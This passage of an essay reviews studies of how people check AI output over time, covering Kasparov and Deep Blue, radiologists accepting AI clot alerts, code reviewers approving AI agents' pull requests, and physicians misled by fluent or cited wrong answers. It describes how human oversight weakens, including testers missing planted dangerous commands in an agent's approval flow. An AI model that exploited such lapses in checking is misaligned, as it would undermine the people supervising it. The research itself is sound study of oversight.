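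It's also possible that the opinion itself moves in jumps, because people ignore evidence until enough of it has built up. Biswas and colleagues tested a model like this and a "sticky" one, in which each rating depends partly on the previous one. With only ten questions per task, they couldn't reliably tell such models apart. When they simulated people who ignored small changes, their method identified the right model only 48% of the time.

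### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, may have made such a switch during a match in May 1997. He had beaten IBM's chess computer in 1989 and again in 1996, but he lost this six-game rematch to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, he believed that computers couldn't properly judge positions in which one side has given up pieces or pawns for other advantages. He won the first game, in which Deep Blue played just as he expected. In game 2 he steered towards the closed positions that computers were supposed to play badly.

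In game 2, Deep Blue outplayed Kasparov with patient manoeuvring, and he resigned after its 45th move. Some hours later, it emerged that he might have saved the game. Hartston (1997) explained in *Chess* that Kasparov could have moved his queen deep into White's position and forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. Deep Blue's team tested the move on the machine, which also evaluated it as a draw.

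Later analysis is less settled. In the TalkChess forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, one participant reports that Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* calls the final position lost after all, while another insists that the queen move draws. In another TalkChess thread, *Deep Blue*, a participant gives a computer line that leaves White with at least practical winning chances. Forum posts are weak evidence, but they are reason enough to prefer the description "possibly drawn" in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

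There are simpler explanations for Kasparov's resignation than a switch to trusting the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat write that he wanted to avoid dragging out the humiliation, and that the draw lay too deep for Deep Blue to find during the game as well. The Independent describes one of Deep Blue's earlier moves as demoralising. An exhausted player can miss a difficult defence without trusting his opponent's judgment. Kasparov may have decided that the machine played brilliantly, assumed that it could not have left him an escape, and stopped looking for one, but that is an inference.

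His later statements don't fit a clean switch either. After game 3, he suggested that human players might have been making Deep Blue's moves. He "knew" how computers played, and he couldn't see how one could find such a strong move in game 2 and then miss an "easy" draw. He had noticed the quality of the play but credited it to humans, which let him keep his low opinion of machines. He repeated the accusation at the press conference after the last game, but a week later he praised Deep Blue for "a very human sense of danger".

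Kasparov also had no long run of Deep Blue successes to learn from. He had won the previous game and the previous match, so if his opinion did change in game 2, it changed because of one astonishing performance. And because he was Deep Blue's opponent, he never had to decide whether to take its advice.

Kasparov's play in game 6 is the best evidence that some of the old view survived. He made a pawn move that allowed a very strong piece sacrifice, Deep Blue played it, and he resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he simply played two familiar moves in the wrong order, but according to the Chess Programming Wiki, he knew the sacrifice was possible and expected the machine to retreat instead.

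## What happens when professionals use AI for years

Hospital records contain thousands of real decisions made over several years. They come closer to showing what happens to people who work with an AI every day than experiments with six games of chess or thirty laboratory questions, which are too short to show it.

### Radiologists and blood clots in the lung

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. More than 30% of untreated patients die of it. Radiologists look for the clot in hundreds of cross-sectional images of the chest.

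The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at eight sites of a large US hospital system between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. Only 187 of the radiologists worked there after the AI's introduction, and the comparison of their diagnoses with the AI's uses 53,880 scans.

When the AI detects a clot, it puts an orange alert on the radiologist's screen with a preview of the suspicious image. The radiologist has usually opened the scan by then, so the alert works as a second opinion.

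In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second, they rejected only about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one in only 2% to 3% of scans throughout.

Those rates are for the hospital system, not for individual radiologists. Five of the eight sites adopted the AI at least ten months after the others, and the average radiologist has a total of only 1.7 years of records from the AI period. Some of the fall may therefore come from newcomers who rejected few alerts from the start. The AI's developer also improved the interface over the same period.

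Radiologists differed greatly in how often they rejected flagged clots. The 95th percentile rejection rate was about 65% in the year of the rollout, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth. The median fell from about 20% to zero, and in each year at least a quarter of radiologists rejected none. Experience made no clear difference. Women rejected 11.6% of flagged clots and men 18.0%.

Chance probably exaggerates this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month and the AI flagged about one in nine, or roughly seven a year. Someone who rejects 12% of alerts in the long run has a 41% chance of rejecting none out of seven. The 44 radiologists with the fewest scans read only 300 between them, so many would have seen one alert or none. A yearly rate of 0% or 50% may therefore reflect one or two decisions rather than a settled attitude.

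### Two ways to reject one alert in five

The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's preview image before signing the report. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into quarters by this measure of engagement:

| Engagement with the AI | Share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 80.9% |
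| Second quarter | 17.8% | 87.7% |
| Third quarter | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 80.8% |

Radiologists who hardly ever looked at the AI's evidence and those who looked most often both rejected about 19% of its alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was skipping the alerts and relying on its own judgment ("passive bypass"), while the second may have been examining the evidence and finding reasons to reject the alerts ("active vetting"). A hospital that monitored only override rates could not tell the groups apart, although more trust in the AI might change their behaviour in very different ways.

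The label "passive bypass" may be unfair to the first group, however. Hovering shows interest in the AI's preview, but every radiologist also had the full scan to read. A radiologist who ignored the preview and studied the scan closely would still be checking the AI's claim. The study doesn't establish which group's rejections were correct, so it can't show whether the label is fair. It also averages engagement over the whole period, so it can't show whether radiologists looked at the AI's evidence less as they came to accept more alerts.

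### Learning or automation bias

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from flagged patients' outcomes that the alerts were usually right. Or they may have developed automation bias and stopped evaluating the alerts themselves. A hospital might also encourage its radiologists to agree with the AI, whatever they think, to avoid liability for missed clots.

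An invented example shows why the override rate can't decide between them. Suppose that the AI flags 100 scans a year, of which 90 show a real clot and 10 are false alarms:

| | Real clots rejected | False alarms rejected | Total rejected | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 21 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 30 | 22 |
| Second year, after learning | 3 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 12 | 4 |
| Second year, after drifting into deference | 10 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 12 | 18 |

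Rejections fall from 30 to 12 whether the radiologists have learned when to trust the AI or have come to defer to it. Wrong decisions also fall in both cases, though by different amounts, so even a rise in overall accuracy would not rule out automation bias. Only the false alarms distinguish the two cases. Radiologists who had learned when to trust the AI would still reject nine of the ten, while those who had come to defer would reject only two, and some of the other eight patients would take blood thinners they didn't need.

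Researchers would therefore need specialists who had not seen the AI's answer to independently diagnose a sample of flagged scans. They could then track how often each radiologist rejected real clots and how often they rejected false alarms from year to year. They could also slip known false alarms into a test set at intervals.

The hospital data are only suggestive. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's alert on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 65.4% of the second scans and both found one on 30.8%. Those percentages imply about 26 patients, too few to show a trend over the years, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

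The mortality figures don't show that the extra agreement was harmless either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but in their table 30-day mortality rises from 4.34% before the AI to 5.13% after it, a difference of more than five standard errors. The AI may not be responsible, because the period after its introduction included the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Separating long use from everything else

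Comparing one year with the next mixes the effect of using an AI with every other change at the hospital. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a trial that would separate them. Some people use the AI throughout and some never use it. Others start at staggered dates, and the rest begin with it and lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can then compare people with different histories on the same day. With invented results, a trial might look like this after a year:

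| History with the AI | Has it today | Right today |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | No | 80% |
| Starts today | Yes | 88% |
| Used it all year | Yes | 84% |
| Used it all year, lost it today | No | 77% |

Newcomers do 8 percentage points better with the AI, which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. People who have used the AI all along do 4 points worse with it than people who start today, a habituation effect of −4 points. Adding these two effects gives the AI's total benefit after a year, 4 points. The bottom row shows the skilling effect. People who have just lost the AI do 3 points worse than people who never had it, which suggests they have lost some of their own skill.

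A negative habituation effect would show that long use had made the AI less helpful, but not why. People might be accepting its errors, or they might have tired of its alerts and begun to ignore them. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out.

A positive effect would be ambiguous too, as their own equations imply. In their model of automation bias, long use makes people more likely to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. In their model of calibrated reliance, people come to agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Take an AI that is right 85% of the time, and let long use shift agreement by 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, the change in accuracy is

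automation bias: 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 20 = +14 points

calibrated reliance: 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 20 = +20 points

Both look like progress. Even this trial would need separate counts of responses to right and wrong advice, as in the clot example.

Few trials examine this kind of change. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI or algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Participants in every trial used the assistance more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the assistance ended. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions. An AI tool did the review's initial search and screening, and one researcher checked and corrected the data, so the count may be slightly off.

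The number of participants required is another obstacle. In simulations of growing automation bias with a strong effect of past use, the staggered trial needed about 175 participants to estimate the AI's overall benefit more accurately than the simpler method of switching the AI on and off at random from case to case. When the effect was half as strong, it needed about 833. The median trial in the review had 89 participants.

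### Why a better AI may get less checking

Automation bias sounds like a lapse, but people can also have good reasons to check an accurate AI less. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, built a model of this. In Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a recruiter can either accept what the AI's signal suggests about a candidate or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. The effort has a cost, C, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. The recruiter makes it only when the AI leaves enough doubt:

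investigate if C ≤ probability that the candidate is good ≤ 1 − C

Suppose C is 0.2 and, for simplicity, every recommendation is equally reliable. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice is worth 0.75 and investigating is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recruiter investigates and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, accepting is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops investigating and is wrong in 15% of cases. Both choices are sensible, but the recruiter makes worse hiring decisions with the more accurate AI.

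Distrust helps in this model. A recruiter who thinks an AI that is 85% accurate is right only 75% of the time keeps investigating and makes no mistakes. Dell'Acqua proves that, under the model's assumptions, underestimating the AI never makes decisions worse. But the model assumes that a person who doubts the AI will investigate and that investigation always finds the truth. Distrust doesn't always lead to useful checking, since the dermatologists described earlier rejected correct and wrong advice at similar rates.

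Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had also tested the applicants' mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. Each recruiter got a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and those with an AI knew how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI, and learned the right answer after each. The results come from the remaining 32, which they judged without feedback.

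Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI and were less likely to follow its advice. They also judged candidates more accurately on average. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but not on the count of right and wrong decisions. Most of the difference came from more experienced recruiters, who did better than less experienced ones with the 75% AI and worse with the 85% and perfect AIs.

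The experiment's results have been overstated. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. In Dell'Acqua's results, however, recruiters with either AI did better on average than those without one. The experiment shows that people may adjust their effort to an AI's accuracy, but the job took about an hour, so the results don't show how effort changes over years.

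Later research has examined how long-term AI use affects skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of endoscopists who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before they began using it routinely to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use did cause it, these doctors would be worse at checking the AI's answers even when they tried.

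Long-term use does not necessarily have this effect on everyone. Riva and colleagues also describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. On a later task without AI, though, mainly the seniors benefited, and the juniors did not improve on average. Neither study tested whether a less accurate AI leads to better decisions.

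### How often an error comes to light

Less checking also changes what people can learn about the AI, because they see fewer of its errors. If people choose at random which answers to check, then

visible errors per case = error rate × share checked × share of errors caught

Here is what happens when an AI improves from 80% to 99% accuracy and its user responds by checking a tenth of its answers instead of half:

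| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers checked | 50% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught when checked | 80% | 80% |
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 2,000 | 100 |
| Errors the user sees | 800 | 8 |
| Errors the user misses | 1,200 | 92 |
| Cases per visible error | 12.5 | 1,250 |

The stronger AI makes a twentieth as many errors as the weaker one, but the user sees only a hundredth as many. The average radiologist in the hospital study read about ten of these scans a month. At that pace, a radiologist would see an error every five weeks with the weaker AI and once in ten years with the stronger one.

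The user is still much better off with the stronger AI, which lets through 92 errors instead of 1,200. But the user now judges it on very little evidence. If a new version were right only 95% of the time, a user who kept checking a tenth of its answers would see an error once in 250 cases, so a radiologist might take two years to notice the lower accuracy.

Unchecked answers can also mislead experts who count every answer that has not visibly failed as correct. They would estimate the weaker AI's accuracy at 92% instead of 80%, so an expert who is right 85% of the time would start following an AI that is worse than they are. Counting only the checked answers gives an estimate of 84%, which is still below the expert's own accuracy and so prevents that mistake.

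The formula is too pessimistic for people who choose well what to check. A radiologist who checks the doubtful alerts will catch more errors than one who checks the same number at random. Some errors are also discovered without any checking, when a patient falls ill or a program crashes. Errors that look like good answers and have no quick consequences are the most likely to go unnoticed.

### Programmers reviewing AI-written code

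Software projects keep a record of how people check code. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which others can read, comment on, approve or send back before the changes become part of the program. AI agents now submit pull requests too.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over seven months in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When the researchers sorted the reviews into tenths by each reviewer's experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

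Growing leniency towards all code doesn't explain this, because approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The AI's pull requests didn't get smaller over the period, so their size doesn't explain it either.

Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were getting used to AI code and inspecting it less. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The AI agents received updates during 2025, and the study has no measure of code quality. The researchers tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time, but this is hard within one person's record because the two increase together.

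The change also fell far short of uncritical acceptance. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Over the whole period, 52 of the 400 never approved anything from an AI agent, and only five approved everything.

Other records of code review point in different directions:

- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents, though someone may have read them without leaving a comment.
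- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review was becoming more common. Among projects that accepted AI agents' pull requests, the share that accepted all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.
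- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a gap between review rates for AI and other code in AI research projects, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, since more projects may now require a review while each reviewer looks less closely. Counts of reviews and comments also don't measure how many errors people catch.

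Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement for an automated alternative to human approval, reports that paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Experienced users may also change how they check the AI's work rather than stop checking it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. This saves effort but catches only mistakes that look unusual.

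*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey in which 51% of developers said they found it difficult to spot faults in plausible-looking AI code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of it. Reviewers with that much to read may check less of it even if their trust in the AI has not grown.

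## Whether experts who trust the source still catch a fluent wrong argument

An expert can read an AI's answer and still miss what is wrong with it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with a racing heart and a history of badly controlled asthma. An AI model identified the heart rhythm, noted that adenosine is the standard first treatment for it, and recommended injecting it. This was a mistake because adenosine can dangerously narrow the airways of someone with asthma. The reference answer was verapamil.

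Both of the model's premises were sound, but it left out the patient's asthma. To catch the mistake, a physician has to know that adenosine is risky in asthma and have a reason to go back to the patient's history when the recommendation sounds like a textbook. The asthma also has to be in the notes. It was in this case, but if nobody had written it down, careful reading would not have helped.

If these conditions are independent of one another, their chances multiply:

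share of wrong answers caught = chance of looking × chance of knowing the point × chance that the flaw is visible

If the chances are 50%, 90% and 80%, the physician catches 36% of wrong answers. If growing trust in the AI halves the chance of looking, the share drops to 18%, even though the physician knows as much medicine as before. People also defer more to an automated answer when it is harder to verify, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

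### Why wrong answers come with good prose and citations

Fluency helps readers judge whether an answer is true only if true answers are fluent more often than false ones. This used to be a fairly safe assumption, since someone who could write a clear page about heart rhythms had usually studied them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the idea back to Descartes, who thought that using words aptly in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. They argue that language models have broken the practical link between apt language and thought. A model can write an assured page on almost any subject, even when it has the facts wrong.

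Readers can look up an AI system's citations, which should make them more informative, but a system can easily attach relevant sources to a wrong answer. The system that Chanda and colleagues built for their dermatology study shows how. It searched guidelines and a textbook for the 50 passages most similar to the question, narrowed them to ten, and gave these to a language model, which chose an answer and listed the passages it had used. Because the search came first, the passages could be about the right disease even when the model chose the wrong treatment.

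Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. Based on the published percentages, at least two of the three thought that a citation supported the AI's answer in 143 of the 168 cases where it was right, and in 11 of the 24 where it was wrong. Without the citations, the odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1. A lack of apparent support lowered them to about 2 to 1, which was a serious warning. Apparent support raised them to 13 to 1, which was only modest reassurance because the answer was probably right anyway.

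Readers may give citations too much credit. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

### Dermatology questions with a source attached

The 46 physicians in the study answered 16 questions each, for 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. Then they saw the AI's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported it, and either kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of that gain may have come from thinking again, since nobody reconsidered a question without the AI.

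As an earlier section described, these physicians distinguished correct from wrong advice fairly well overall. The picture changes when the cases are split by whether the physician thought that a citation supported the AI:

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice when initially wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
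| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when the wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, and in 2 of 25 when it didn't. That means they kept the right answer in 34.8% of cases with an apparent source (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%) and 92% without one (the interval starts at 79%). The samples are small, but the intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

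The cause is harder to determine. The researchers asked physicians to rate the citations after showing them the AI's answer, rather than assigning good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted their first answer might have read the passages generously, and one who knew the subject well might have seen at once that they proved nothing. In both cases, the physician's knowledge would explain both the rating and the final decision, and the citation itself might have had little influence.

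The right-hand column is encouraging for content checking. In about half of the cases where a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician looked at the evidence and found that it didn't support the AI. In those cases, physicians nearly always kept their own answers. The left-hand column covers physicians who looked at the evidence and were satisfied that it supported the AI. They accepted wrong advice 65% of the time and correct advice 77% of the time, but with so few wrong answers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

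The study also required physicians to rate every passage before moving on, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. In practice, a busy doctor who trusts the AI may never open its sources. The physicians never learned whether the AI had been right, so they could not come to trust it based on its track record. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and a familiar name might have made a passage more persuasive.

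### Physicians who had learned about AI errors

Physicians might check a language model's advice more carefully if they knew how these models fail. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

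Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Blinded reviewers scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases where it appeared, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

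Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI, and some of the gap would have appeared even if nobody had believed a planted error. If physicians scored 70% alone and 85% with correct advice, a physician who rejected all three planted errors would score 85% on three cases and 70% on the other three, averaging 77.5%. That is 7.5 points below a colleague who received correct advice on every case, only because the first physician got less help.

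The trial therefore shows that training did not make up for bad advice, but not how often physicians accepted that advice. Chanda and colleagues measured this directly, on a smaller scale, by counting the correct answers that physicians gave up.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes may also give experts little reason to check any particular answer. In a later trial using the same method, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation.

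### Ten correct suggestions, then twelve wrong ones

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that, unlike these two studies, first gave physicians reason to trust the AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

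| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to read a mammogram correctly when the system's suggestion was wrong. But they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong, after only ten correct suggestions from a system they had never used before.

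This is the closest test of whether experts who have been given reason to trust an AI still catch its errors, but it leaves two gaps. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions, so it is unclear whether those made them more trusting or whether they would have followed the AI from the first image. The AI also gave a category without any argument, so the radiologists could check it only by reading the mammogram themselves, which is their job. A written argument would have given them more to criticize, but also more reasons to accept the AI's suggestion.

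The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment, who had seen a chatbot be right four times, accepted its false arguments about as often as its true ones. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which experts read a series of correct arguments and then a wrong one. The radiologists' results suggest that experts would do somewhat better than the students but still often fail, though this is an inference.

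### When the AI displays its steps

An expert might find flaws more easily if the AI showed how it reached its answer. Yan and colleagues compared two forms of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model. The "agentic" form could search the literature, examine parts of an image and use clinical calculators, and it displayed each step. The other form reasoned without tools. In the asthma case, the form without tools recommended adenosine. The agentic form first considered adenosine too, but it looked up the drug's safety in asthma, found the warning in a guideline and switched to verapamil.

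Three physicians reviewed 315 difficult cases without knowing which form of the AI had produced which reasoning. They judged the agentic form's reasoning more trustworthy in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, which was the reason in 119 of them. Yet its final answer was right in only 110 of the 315 cases, so in at least 155 of the 265 cases the physicians preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

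They also ranked the final answers of both forms and of an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted a correct answer as wrongly rejected if it did not come first, and a wrong answer as wrongly accepted if it did:

| | Agentic form | Form without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers wrongly rejected | 4.6% (5 cases) | 52.9% (37 cases) |
| Wrong answers wrongly accepted | 23.9% (49 cases) | 27.4% (67 cases) |

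Displaying the steps seems to have almost eliminated unjustified distrust but done little to reduce unjustified trust. A system that shows its steps could persuade sceptics to trust it without making its mistakes easier to catch.

Both rows look more dramatic than they are because the physicians could rank only one answer first. When both forms gave the same correct answer and the physician preferred the agentic version, the other counted as wrongly rejected, though the physician may have fully agreed with it. When all three models were wrong, the physician still had to rank one first, so the figure of about a quarter includes answers that a physician considered the least bad of three and would never have used on a patient. With only three physicians, individual habits could also have shaped the results.

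The physicians did reject the agentic reasoning in 50 cases, most often complaining that it went round in circles (21 cases) or misapplied the evidence it had found (15). Checking the content should catch misapplied evidence, but an answer that goes round in circles can still be right. Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the 50 answers were wrong, so it is unclear how well the physicians' objections matched real errors.

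### Lay people who stopped saying "I don't know"

Much larger experiments with the public test the second requirement, a reason to look, on its own. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to an AI whose accuracy they secretly controlled. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

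Shaw and Nave report that people surrendered more if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or took less pleasure in thinking hard. Many of these people could probably have solved more of the puzzles if they had tried. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, participants in an experiment that rewarded accuracy rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20%, but still accepted most of it. A reward can't teach anyone logic, so the participants who caught more errors must have been looking harder.

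A doctor who is unsure whether to keep her own answer or adopt the AI's can instead order a test or ask a colleague, but she first has to admit that she is unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied such admissions in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, because the language model they used almost always got such details wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

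In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, access to AI also reduced the share of questions people got right from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence, measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

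Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In one of these, 843 people took part, and those in the paid groups saw a reminder of the rule with every question:

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
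| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment made people with AI consult it less often, decline to answer slightly more often and get more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without AI. Under this rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Based on the table, paid participants lost an average of about half a cent per question without AI and six cents with it.

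Marcoccia and colleagues seem too harsh when they argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and nobody told them the right answers along the way. Someone who believed from experience that chatbots are usually right had good reason to answer. The experiments do show that short, confident answers gave people no warning that these questions were different.

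None of this shows how experts behave in their own field. A film scholar, for example, might have known the colour of the turtle. But experts also face questions at the edge of their knowledge, and the quiz players described earlier nearly always accepted an AI's answer when they had none of their own.

### Experts who were harder to mislead

Some evidence is more favourable to experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate and a visual explanation of it. One common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), an expert who had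 been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate after seeing the AI's wrong one.

This figure understates the risk, because the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, where this kind of error could not happen. Counted the same way, the rate for Chanda and colleagues' physicians would be only 17 of 736, or about 2%, although they gave in 35% of the time when wrong advice contradicted a correct initial answer. The pathologists' rate in cases where the error was possible must be above 7%, but Rosbach and colleagues don't report it.

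The experts switched to the AI's side of the cutoff only 67 times. Harmful changes slightly outnumbered helpful ones, in which the AI was right and the expert had been wrong, by 38 to 29, even though the AI made the experts' percentage estimates more accurate on average. Some of the harmful changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal. Someone who says 27% one week might say 23% a fortnight later, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

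More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Reliance averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 and fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced. The researchers did not test whether veterans resisted wrong estimates more than correct ones, so this could reflect good judgment or the general reluctance to change one's mind that other experts have shown. Harmful changes were no more common when the experts had only ten seconds per image, but the estimates that resulted from those changes were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without the time limit.

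The strongest evidence in the experts' favor comes from a study of written explanations, in which Tschandl, Daneshjou, Ghassemi and their co-authors gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians an AI that diagnosed skin diseases, with different kinds of explanation. Explanations from a language model made lay people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that wrong AI advice did not mislead the physicians, and that they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation.

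Medical students seem closer to the lay people. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. So some of the protection probably comes from training.

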